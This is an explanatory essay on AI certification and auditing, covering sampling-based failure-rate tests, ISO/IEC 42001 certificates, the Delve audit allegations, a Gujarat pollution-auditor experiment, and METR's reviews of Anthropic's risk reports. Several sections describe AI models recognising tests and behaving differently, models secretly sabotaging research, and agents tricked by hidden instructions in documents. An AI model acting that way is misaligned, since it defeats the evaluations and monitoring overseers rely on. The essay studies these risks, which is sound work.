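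Many products will make a few mistakes, and a test that allows for them has to be larger. A company that allows one failure needs 473 trials to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and one that allows two needs 628. The company has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures beforehand. If it starts with 299 trials, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 473, a detector with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

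Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a lower standard. The software must be more than 90% accurate, and it gets 94 of 100 cases right. Software that was exactly 90% accurate would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, so the result isn't convincing enough. With 188 of 200 right, also 94%, that probability falls to 3.2% and the software passes.

### What a pass proves

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent random draws from the domain, so 299 photographs of the same 30 parts don't count as 299 trials. It also assumes that the customer uses exactly the system the tester examined, that the kinds of cases and their proportions haven't changed since the test, and that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

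If all this is true, a pass is strong evidence that the product fails in fewer than 1% of cases of the stated kind. The certificate is also one of the few for which anyone can calculate how often good and bad products would earn it. The table gives these rates for the test with 299 trials and no failures allowed.

| True failure rate | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
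| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

Better products pass much more often, as they must for the certificate to be informative. But the test rejects most products that are only slightly better than the limit. One that fails half as often as allowed is still rejected almost four times in five. A company with such a product would have a better chance of passing if it planned a larger test that allows some failures.

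The 95% means that the test passes at most 5% of products whose failure rate is at or above the limit. It is easily mistaken for the probability that a certified product meets the limit. If every applicant's product failed exactly 1% of the time, about one in 20 would pass, and all of those certificates would be wrong.

Testing how well a product works for a small group requires a separate sample of that group. If 15 of the 299 cases in a test of skin-cancer software showed dark skin, correct answers on all 15 would rule out only a failure rate above about 18% for those patients. To show a rate below 1%, the company would need 299 cases with dark skin.

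### When the inputs change

Schweighofer and colleagues list mistakes they have seen in audits. Some developers planned to sell a system throughout Europe but tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Others imitated difficult operating conditions by putting filters on ordinary photographs, so neither the training data nor the test data included the real conditions.

They also give a limit on how much damage a change of inputs can do. Let p be the distribution of cases in the test, r the distribution in later use, and d(p, r) the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. As long as the right answer for each input stays the same,

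|error under r − error under p| ≤ d(p, r)

Suppose a factory's detector fails on 1% of parts, and then one part in ten starts to come in a new colour that nobody tested. The distance between the tested distribution and the new one is 0.1, so the failure rate can't rise above 11%. The exact worst case is 10.9%, if the detector fails on every part in the new colour. This limit is guaranteed, but it may be too high for a customer who paid for a 1% failure rate.

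The formula gives the factory something to monitor. The factory may be unable to label every part it makes, but it can measure whether new photographs still resemble those in the test, and check a labelled sample if they don't. Some changes are harmless. If production shifts from red parts to blue ones and the detector works well on both, the certificate's limit still holds.

Monitoring the inputs doesn't help when the right answers for the same inputs change. In a recession, applicants with the same income and savings as before may default more often. A loan model would then make more mistakes and the formula wouldn't apply, but the bank would find out only when people stopped paying, because the inputs would still look normal.

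### When the developer updates the model

A statistical guarantee holds only for the exact version tested. Retraining can improve a model on average and still make it worse at something it used to do well. The 2021 catalogue therefore requires recertification even after small changes, though usually with a shorter audit.

Another problem is that repeating the test for each new version raises the total risk of a wrong pass. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing each test. If a developer keeps retraining it without improving it, and tests each version on new samples, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 50%. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to keep the total risk at 5%.

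In *fixed-sequence testing*, every version is tested at the 5% level, but the series ends with the first version that fails. The *fallback procedure* allows testing to continue after a failure. The developer divides the 5% among the planned versions in advance, for example 1% for each of five. If a version passes, its level is added to the next version's, so the second is tested at 2%, the third at 3%, and so on. After a version fails, the next is tested at only its own 1%. At that level, a developer needs 459 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1%, instead of the 299 needed at 5%.

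This could work for a product with a new version every year but would be impractical for one that changes every week. Schweighofer and colleagues call the question a subject of ongoing research.

### When someone is trying to make it fail

Testing on a random sample can miss rare failures that an attacker would look for. If one possible photograph in a billion made the scratch detector fail, a tester with 3 million random photographs would almost certainly miss it, and the certificate would correctly state a tiny failure rate. A dishonest supplier who found such a photograph could still use it to make the detector fail every time.

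Such inputs exist for many neural networks. An attacker can make a program mistake a pig for an airliner by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. Inputs that fool one model often fool others trained on similar data, so the attacker may not need access to the target model.

Nessler and colleagues say that random tests can't measure the risk of attack. TÜV Austria's scheme handles it separately, by requiring the developer to identify possible attacks, consider defences, and test the model with current attack methods. This is worth doing, but it supports a weaker claim. A random test gives a limit on the failure rate, whereas an unsuccessful attack shows only that these testers didn't succeed with these methods. Schweighofer and colleagues leave some other threats for later work, including secret backdoors in training data and misuse of language models.

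### When nobody can say what the domain is

People ask general-purpose chatbots for recipes, legal advice and computer code, and their requests change over time, so no tester can draw a random sample from everything that anyone might type. Nessler and colleagues suggest testing a narrower domain, users' typical first messages. A tester could collect these messages and measure how often the chatbot's answers are wrong or discriminatory.

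A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer keeps rephrasing the question until the chatbot gives the desired one. Nessler and colleagues point out that even a user who means no harm is then doing what an attacker does. A failure rate measured on first messages is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent user can get out of the system. In 2025 Schweighofer and colleagues still listed the assessment of such models, which have no specific intended use, as future work.

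AI agents are a further difficulty because they carry out tasks over many steps. The situation an agent faces at step 50 depends on what it did in the first 49, so the steps aren't independent trials. A tester could count each whole task as one trial, but 299 trials would then require 299 complete tasks, and somebody would have to judge whether each one went well.

The method can still work for a narrow product built on a general-purpose model. If a company uses such a model only to sort customers' emails into complaints, orders and everything else, a tester can draw real emails at random and check how the model sorts them. The company would also need the model's developer to promise not to change the model without notice.

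### When the system can tell that it is being tested

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during the test. The measurements were accurate, but only for how the cars ran in the laboratory.

Something similar could happen with AI without anyone programming it. Developers and outside testers have reported that advanced language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they do. How often this affects real test results is uncertain. A simple scratch detector is unlikely to have this problem because it processes one photograph at a time, and a single photograph contains little that would reveal a test.

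If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, a larger sample does not help. The tester measures P(failure | test), the failure rate when the system detects a test, but the customer needs P(failure | use), the failure rate in use. Three million trials without a failure would give a very precise estimate of only the first rate.

A better approach is to record what the system does for customers and have experts judge a random sample afterwards. There is then no separate test for the system to detect. But customers are exposed to any failures in the meantime, so this suits an email sorter better than a system that could injure someone.

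### A pilot certificate at a bank

Other certifiers also assess individual AI systems but rely less on sampling. In *Context-specific certification of AI systems*, Brogle, Kallina and colleagues (2025) propose that independent third parties certify systems for a particular use until regulation catches up. They also study a pilot in the financial industry. A Canadian pilot from 2023, which may be the same one, is an example of this kind of certification.

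The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit membership organisation, assessed software at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta. The software, Next Best Conversation, suggests what staff should discuss with a customer. According to the institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*, it first adapted its criteria to this use by researching whom the software might affect and consulting experts. The bank then answered the institute's questions and supplied documents, and the company Fairly AI helped to test points that needed special expertise. The institute scored the answers and issued a provisional certificate.

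The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) gives a less promotional account. The scheme had about 100 questions, and the institute changed or removed around five because of the pilot. The institute both wrote the criteria and did the assessment, and it had no formal auditor. The council thought trained assessors would improve the process. It also reports that the institute was not allowed to coach the bank, ATB, during the pilot. But ATB was a member of the institute and had built up its responsible-AI work with the institute's support, so the certificate was partly a judgement on the institute's own advice.

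Both schemes tie their certificates to a stated use, but they produce different kinds of evidence. A buyer of the scratch detector can learn that it fails on fewer than 1% of parts, and can ask for the sampling procedure in order to repeat the test. A score for documents and answers does not give a failure rate, and another assessor might give a different score. The council found that even choosing suitable ranges for performance measures took some adjustment.

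However, the bank's questions included consumer protection and accountability, which no error rate covers. It is also unclear what would count as a failure of Next Best Conversation. Photographs can be labeled by whether they show a scratch, but there is no such label for the right thing to discuss with a customer. The bank could count how often customers bought what the software suggested, but a customer might buy a product she would have been better off without.

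## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the Delve allegations

The pilot certificate at ATB Financial covered one piece of software, but a company can also seek a certificate for how it manages AI in general. The main standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for creating, running and continually improving an "AI management system", according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register of companies' credentials.

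A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set its aims and check whether it is meeting them. If the bank with the loan model applies for a certificate, its managers have to adopt an AI policy and assign named people to carry it out. Staff have to list what could go wrong with the model, judge how likely and serious each risk is, and decide what to do about it. They also have to assess how the model could affect applicants and society. The bank then has to monitor the results, audit itself, have senior managers review the findings, and correct its mistakes.

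An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, keeping logs, and giving people a way to report problems. The bank may leave out a control if it explains why in a document called a statement of applicability.

The standard requires the bank to define how it tests its models, but sets no minimum accuracy. As under the EU AI Act's internal control, the bank also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It can get the certificate even if its model wrongly flags far more good borrowers in one group than in another, provided it assessed the gap, accepted it and kept the records. An auditor might challenge plainly unreasonable criteria, but the standard contains no numerical limits to judge them against.

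The certificate still has some value. A bank that reviews its models on a schedule is more likely to notice when a recession makes one of them less accurate, and an employee who spots the problem knows whom to tell.

### How the audit runs

Certifiers of management systems follow a general ISO/IEC standard, which divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the bank's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff and examine records to check whether the bank does what its documents describe. The bank must fix any serious failure before it gets the certificate, and whoever decides whether to grant it can't have taken part in the audit. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit, and a new certificate requires another full audit.

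The certifier is not allowed to sell the bank advice on its management system. This rule is stricter than TrustArc's arrangement for the TRUSTe seal, but the bank still chooses and pays the certifier.

Auditors look at a sample of the records. Suppose the bank has 50 AI systems, has neglected the risk assessments for five of them, and the auditors pick five files at random. The probability that they miss all the neglected ones is

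(45/50) × (44/49) × (43/48) × (42/47) × (41/46) ≈ 58%

Good auditors do better than this by choosing the riskiest systems first, if the bank's own list shows which those are.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. Without such rules, a certifier could send someone who had only audited factories, or compete for customers by offering a one-day visit.

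Accreditation bodies are supposed to check that certifiers follow these rules, but this oversight is new. In September 2025, the British accreditation body, UKAS, was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers as part of what it described as a global project, according to *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT. Certifiers can issue certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

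### Anthropic's certificate

On 13 January 2025, the AI developer Anthropic (2025) announced that it had obtained accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The company described the certification as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and reduce the risks of its AI systems.

That claim is about a framework, and this kind of audit can support it. The announcement's headline refers to certification "for responsible AI", which is easier to misread. A customer might take it to mean that an outsider had examined Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that it behaves responsibly.

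ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require auditors to ask a chatbot any questions. Suppose a certified company's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in one in 10,000 conversations. Auditors would want to know whether users could report this, who would read the reports, and whether the company had acted on earlier ones. The company could answer all of these satisfactorily while the chatbot kept giving the advice, because nobody had reported it yet.

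A developer can also replace every model it sells without needing a new certificate. This is sensible for a certificate about management, since the people and routines may stay the same, and it avoids the problem TÜV Austria has with products that change every week. But the certificate gives a buyer no information about how the new model differs from the old one. To judge that, someone has to examine the models and the evidence about them, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk.

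Well-managed companies may produce better-behaved models on average. Testing this would require comparing the models of certified and uncertified developers on tests that neither the developers nor the certifiers designed, much as Edelman did with websites. The comparison would be difficult because few companies train the most capable models, and those companies differ in many ways besides certification.

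Anthropic's certificate was also issued only 13 months after the standard was published and about six months before ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for certifiers. No such rules had been published before then, so the certifier's accreditation could not have been based on them. This doesn't mean the audit was poor, but a renewal under the newer rules would be easier for an outsider to interpret.

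### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced in 2025, is a standard for certifying a product, an AI agent such as one that answers customers' complaints and issues refunds. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, data protection and accountability. An auditor reviews the developer's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a document it has to read. The certificate lasts a year, and the agent must undergo new technical tests at least every three months.

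For a company that wants to let an agent issue refunds, these quarterly tests are closer to the right evidence than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because testers have tried to trick the agent into paying a fraudster. Testing every quarter also takes account of how quickly these products change, although a developer that updates its agent every week could release a dozen untested versions between tests.

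Like the simulated attacks in TÜV Austria's scheme, these tests can't put a limit on how often a real attacker would succeed. The buyer also needs to know which tools the agent had during the test. An agent that could only look up orders might do no harm in the test but lose the buyer money once it is allowed to issue refunds.

AIUC also arranges insurance against AI agents' failures. An insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to turn away bad agents, whereas TRUSTe had no such reason to turn away bad websites. AIUC has less reason to be strict if another company pays the claims, because it then gains from approving more agents, much as an ordinary certifier does.

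### The Delve allegations

Management audits depend heavily on documents, and in March 2026 an anonymous group accused the start-up Delve of mass-producing them. Delve sold software that was supposed to use AI to prepare companies for security and privacy audits in days. Two former MIT students founded the company in 2023, and investors valued it at about $300 million in 2025.

Most of the allegations concern SOC 2, a report that American business customers often require from software suppliers. An accounting firm examines the supplier's security controls, such as limits on who can log in to its servers, and gives an opinion on them. SOC 2 is not an AI standard. Delve also advertised support for ISO/IEC 42001, but the count of near-identical reports that made the case famous includes only SOC 2 reports.

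*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an article by former Delve customers who compared their experiences, traces the affair to a spreadsheet that Delve had allegedly left public. The spreadsheet linked to hundreds of customers' audit reports. The former customers said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms signed them without doing the work.

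According to the article, the platform also offered one customer ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, three invented security incidents for a practice exercise, and ten standard risks to adopt as the company's risk assessment. The article reports that a public "trust page" listed security measures before the company had done anything. The list included a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, but the company only ever had an automated scan.

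Delve's low price should perhaps have been a warning. According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. The $6,000 offer also included preparation for ISO 27001, a security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have covered only $30 an hour.

DeepDelver writes that Delve misled its customers, but also admits that its own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and that this technically meant lying to any client, auditor or investor who received them. If the account is accurate, Delve supplied the false statements and at least one customer knowingly adopted them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications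 may face liability and attention from regulators.

### What Delve replied

Delve denied the allegations, saying that its templates are ordinary documentation aids, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that only independent auditors issue the final reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarity between reports to standard industry templates. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that the founders called the affair a cyberattack and a smear campaign in a video on 3 April, and said it relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots.

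The reply about templates is partly convincing. Two companies that require long passwords can reasonably describe this in the same words, and an auditor who tests 400 companies with the same procedure will describe it similarly each time. Similarity matters more in the parts of a report that should differ, such as the description of each company's systems and the evidence and problems the auditor found. Templates would not excuse a conclusion written before the auditor had seen any evidence.

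The reports alone can't settle whether that happened. The audit firms' working papers could, because they should show who tested what and when. An investigator could compare those dates with the dates on the draft conclusions. How the group got the spreadsheet matters legally, but is irrelevant to whether the auditors did their work.

Some of Delve's business partners left before the allegations were resolved. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". According to Inc., the customers Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms. These decisions show that the partners saw a risk to themselves, but a company may leave a supplier under suspicion without knowing whether the suspicion is justified.

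The latest public account of the official position comes from CertPro (2026), another compliance company. It reports that, as of May 2026, the allegations were still in dispute and no regulator had publicly concluded that Delve had committed fraud or issued invalid certifications. The allegations were therefore unproven, but the absence of a public finding does not clear Delve.

A month before the allegations appeared, accountants had warned about this kind of report. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, an auditor said that a savvy business partner would spot a cookie-cutter report and might reject it. That may be too optimistic, because a buyer normally sees one supplier's report, and a well-written template looks fine on its own. DeepDelver could count near-identical reports only because a leak had put hundreds of them in one place.

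According to DeepDelver, customers were also told that no Delve client had ever failed an audit. That record could be legitimate if Delve sent companies to the auditor only once they were ready. But if auditors approve every company regardless of the evidence, a favorable report is not evidence that a company met the requirements.

ISO/IEC 42001 faces the same danger because its auditors read many of the same documents: policies, lists of risks, minutes of management meetings and training records. Software can fill in all of these for a company that has never discussed its AI systems. To detect this, an auditor has to ask for something a template can't contain. At the bank, the auditor could pick a real complaint about the loan model and ask the employee who handled it what she did.

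### An experiment with pollution auditors

Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have a reason to approve them, but it is hard to tell from individual scandals how much this matters. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect. Factories with a high potential for pollution must have an audit every year, and normally each factory hires and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 factories and worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for them.

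The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Ordinary audits cost about 24,000 rupees, less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the required samples.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the audited sites, usually within two weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places without warning.
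- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some factories that still had ordinary audits. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limits.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
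| Within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The ordinary audits' readings for airborne particles are unlikely to have an innocent explanation. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Many auditors seem to have made up readings that were low enough to satisfy the regulator but not so low that they looked suspicious.

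To test whether the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors, Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so their honesty depended on who paid them and who checked their work.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

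The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution, but mostly not enough to comply. The regulator's penalties explain this fairly well, because a factory slightly over the limit faced little risk of a severe penalty even if its auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

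The researchers introduced the parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. They also note that the experiment lasted only two years, and that auditors might eventually collude with the engineers who rechecked their work.

### Would the same reform work for AI?

New York City's bias audits are the closest match among the AI instruments. An impact ratio, like a pollution reading, is a number that two competent people should be able to reproduce from the same data. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that employers contribute to, and have someone else recalculate a fifth of the ratios from the original applicant records. The city would still have to find employers that use such software without publishing any audit results.

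A certificate for the scratch detector could work in a similar way. A second tester would draw a new random sample of parts and see whether the failure rate was consistent with the first result. Rechecking an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be harder. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a bank's risk assessment is adequate, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had been careless. A recheck could still catch cruder failures, such as a meeting that never took place or an interview the auditor never held.

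The law also required the Gujarat factories to have an audit, and the regulator could shut them down. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so a company that disliked its assigned auditor could switch to a certifier that let it choose, or go without a certificate. Assigning auditors would work better with the EU's notified bodies, because the law already requires the providers of some biometric systems to use them. For those providers, a public authority could choose the assessor and collect the fee.

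A Gujarat auditor spent about a day at the factory in each of three seasons, but an outsider may need weeks or months to understand an AI developer's systems. Much of that effort is wasted if a new auditor arrives every year. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year where it takes time to get to know a client. Developers would also worry about showing trade secrets to an assessor they had not chosen, especially one who might work for a competitor next.

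Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst offenders. An honest but unfavourable audit of an AI system changes little if the developer can keep it private and go on selling the system. Several of the New York auditors' clients paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it.

The main lesson that transfers is about incentives. Gujarat's system already had sensible rules on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Even so, the ordinary audits falsely reported compliance for 29% of readings.

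### Three ways to improve the auditors

That result is awkward for the British roadmap of September 2025, which plans to start with qualifications. At the time, 524 companies in the UK sold AI assurance, DSIT's term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. DSIT found the quality of their services unclear. Some certificates in AI assurance skills already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. DSIT compared three remedies and left the certification of AI products out of scope.

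| Remedy | Example | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individual auditors | An auditor shows that she understands machine learning, law and risk | Customers can recognise qualified people | Few suitable courses exist, and the boundaries of the profession are unsettled |
| Certify audit processes | A firm gets a quality mark for its method of testing for bias | Different firms' audits become more consistent | Methods are still changing, and certification is slow and expensive |
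| Accredit audit firms | UKAS confirms that a firm is competent and impartial | Customers can look the firm up in a public register | There are few standards to accredit firms against |

DSIT preferred to start with individual auditors. Its case against certifying processes seems sound for now. A quality mark for one way of testing for bias could lead people to think experts agree on the method when they don't, and could discourage firms from adopting a better one. DSIT also cites a comparable scheme for security products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms did not take part because of the cost.

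Work on the plan continued into 2026, although the government that published it has since left office. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the trade association techUK, reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on qualifications and that techUK leads an industry advisory group.

Requiring auditors to be qualified would help prevent honest mistakes. An auditor who doesn't know that images of the same patient can end up in both the training data and the test data will miss the problem, even if she is independent and paid a bonus for accuracy. But the Gujarat auditors had the required degrees, and only accounting firms may sign SOC 2 reports. If DeepDelver's allegations are true, the firms in the Delve case broke existing professional rules on independence.

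Accreditation comes closest to dealing with incentives, because an accreditation body can suspend a certifier if it finds out that the certifier approves everyone. Accreditors read certifiers' files and sit in on some audits, but an observed auditor will presumably do the interviews properly that day. In Gujarat, the engineers instead came unannounced after the audits and took their own measurements.

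An accreditor could copy this by repeating a small random share of audits, and mass approval without checking would be the easiest abuse to catch. If a certifier issued 400 certificates a year without looking at the evidence, and the accreditor independently gave each a 1% chance of a repeat audit, the probability that it would repeat at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

About four repeat audits a year would be enough, assuming each would expose the missing work. If a certifier cut corners on only five of its 400 audits, four repeat audits would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of those five. Catching that certifier would take many more repeat audits or an employee willing to report it.

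## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, but not whether its models could do serious harm. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now publish risk reports, and outsiders sometimes review these reports. The most detailed reviews come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a California non-profit that studies what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they are.

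METR doesn't issue certificates. It reads a company's argument that its models are safe enough, then publishes how far it agrees and why.

### Anthropic's claim

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July. One section deals with *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for example by secretly sabotaging research it is supposed to help with. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report in February.

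Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of eight claims. One is that the models are probably not hiding any strong abilities. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment that affects everything a model does. Others concern milder or rarer kinds of misalignment, the safeguards that should limit the damage, and whether Anthropic has thought of all the important dangers.

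A reviewer with a checklist might ask whether the company monitors how its staff use its models, and Anthropic could truthfully answer yes. In an argument like this, monitoring matters only because it makes a particular kind of harm less likely, so a reviewer can ask how much harm the monitoring would catch and whether the conclusion would still hold without it.

The reviewer also has to judge whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Anthropic gives four reasons to think that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It claims only that each reason on its own makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

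Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that a model is as likely to be misaligned as not, and that each of the four findings would turn up a third as often for a misaligned model as for a sound one. If the findings are independent, the odds of misalignment fall from 1 to

(1/3)⁴ = 1/81

which is a probability of about 1.2%. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could make several findings look reassuring for the same reason. In the extreme case the four findings are worth only one, the odds are 1/3, and the probability of misalignment is 25%. (These numbers are invented.) Anthropic itself lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

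### What METR concluded in October

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to take the company's descriptions of its tests and monitoring largely on trust. METR had more information a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview its staff.

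METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence they read was true.

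The reason for METR's agreement matters because it affects how long the conclusion will hold. As a rough model, a catastrophe requires that a model is misaligned, that it is capable of causing one, and that the safeguards fail:

risk = P(misaligned) × P(capable) × P(safeguards fail)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Now imagine a company that thinks its model has a 2% chance of being misaligned and its safeguards a 20% chance of failing, and a reviewer who puts these at 20% and 50%. They agree about what the model is capable of.

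| | Company's estimate of the risk | Reviewer's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model has a 1% chance of being capable enough | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| Model has a 50% chance of being capable enough | 0.2% | 5% |

These figures come from neither Anthropic nor METR. In the first row, both sides could call the risk low, though the reviewer's estimate is 25 times the company's. In the second row, the ratio is the same, but the reviewer would presumably no longer call the risk low. If the risk from July's models is low mainly because their capabilities are limited, a reader can infer very little about the next models from agreement about July's.

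### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring on a different part of Anthropic's February report. There, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

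Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

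A reviewer of a risk report has to judge both whether the risk is low and whether the company has shown that it is. METR concluded that the risk was probably low but that the company hadn't shown it. A single pass or fail can't express both conclusions. A pass would have endorsed evidence that METR thought poor, and a fail would have suggested that the model was dangerous, which METR didn't believe.

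Certification normally settles whether a developer has proved that its model meets a requirement. Based on METR's assessment, Anthropic would have failed in October if the requirement had been to rule out misalignment confidently, even though METR thought the models were probably safe for the time being. Refusing the certificate would have been right, but the public would have learned less from the refusal than from METR's review, because a certificate can be refused either when a model seems dangerous or when its developer hasn't proved its case.

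A reasoned judgement can also include advice. METR's spring review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, assesses whether the company has supplied enough information about each major claim and how rigorous the analysis is, and recommends ways to reduce risk. For example, METR suggested that Anthropic survey more people and report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

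A clear advantage of a pass mark is that two examiners who apply it to the same data should get the same result. Careful reviewers who read Anthropic's report might disagree about whether the risk is low, and there are no past catastrophes to check their judgments against. Readers therefore have to judge a reviewer's reasoning, so they need to see the evidence behind it.

### The evidence METR could not publish

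In November METR published the results of a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because models that help build better models could speed up AI progress so much that safety work can't keep up.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data on how it trains its models, how much computing power it uses for each kind of training, and how unreleased models score on tests. METR also saw the company's forecasts and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

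The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the findings, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz also shows why inside access was valuable. With the internal models included, the findings no longer fit a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace, which someone who looked only at released models could still argue for.

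However, readers of the assessment can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR, the company's reason was that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

That reason for the redactions is serious. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing a method that speeds it up could increase the danger. But the same reason would apply to almost anything interesting in an assessment like this, since evidence of how a company sped up its research often describes how to do it. Anthropic also has a business interest in keeping such methods from its rivals. An outsider can't tell how many of the redactions the danger required without reading the redacted text.

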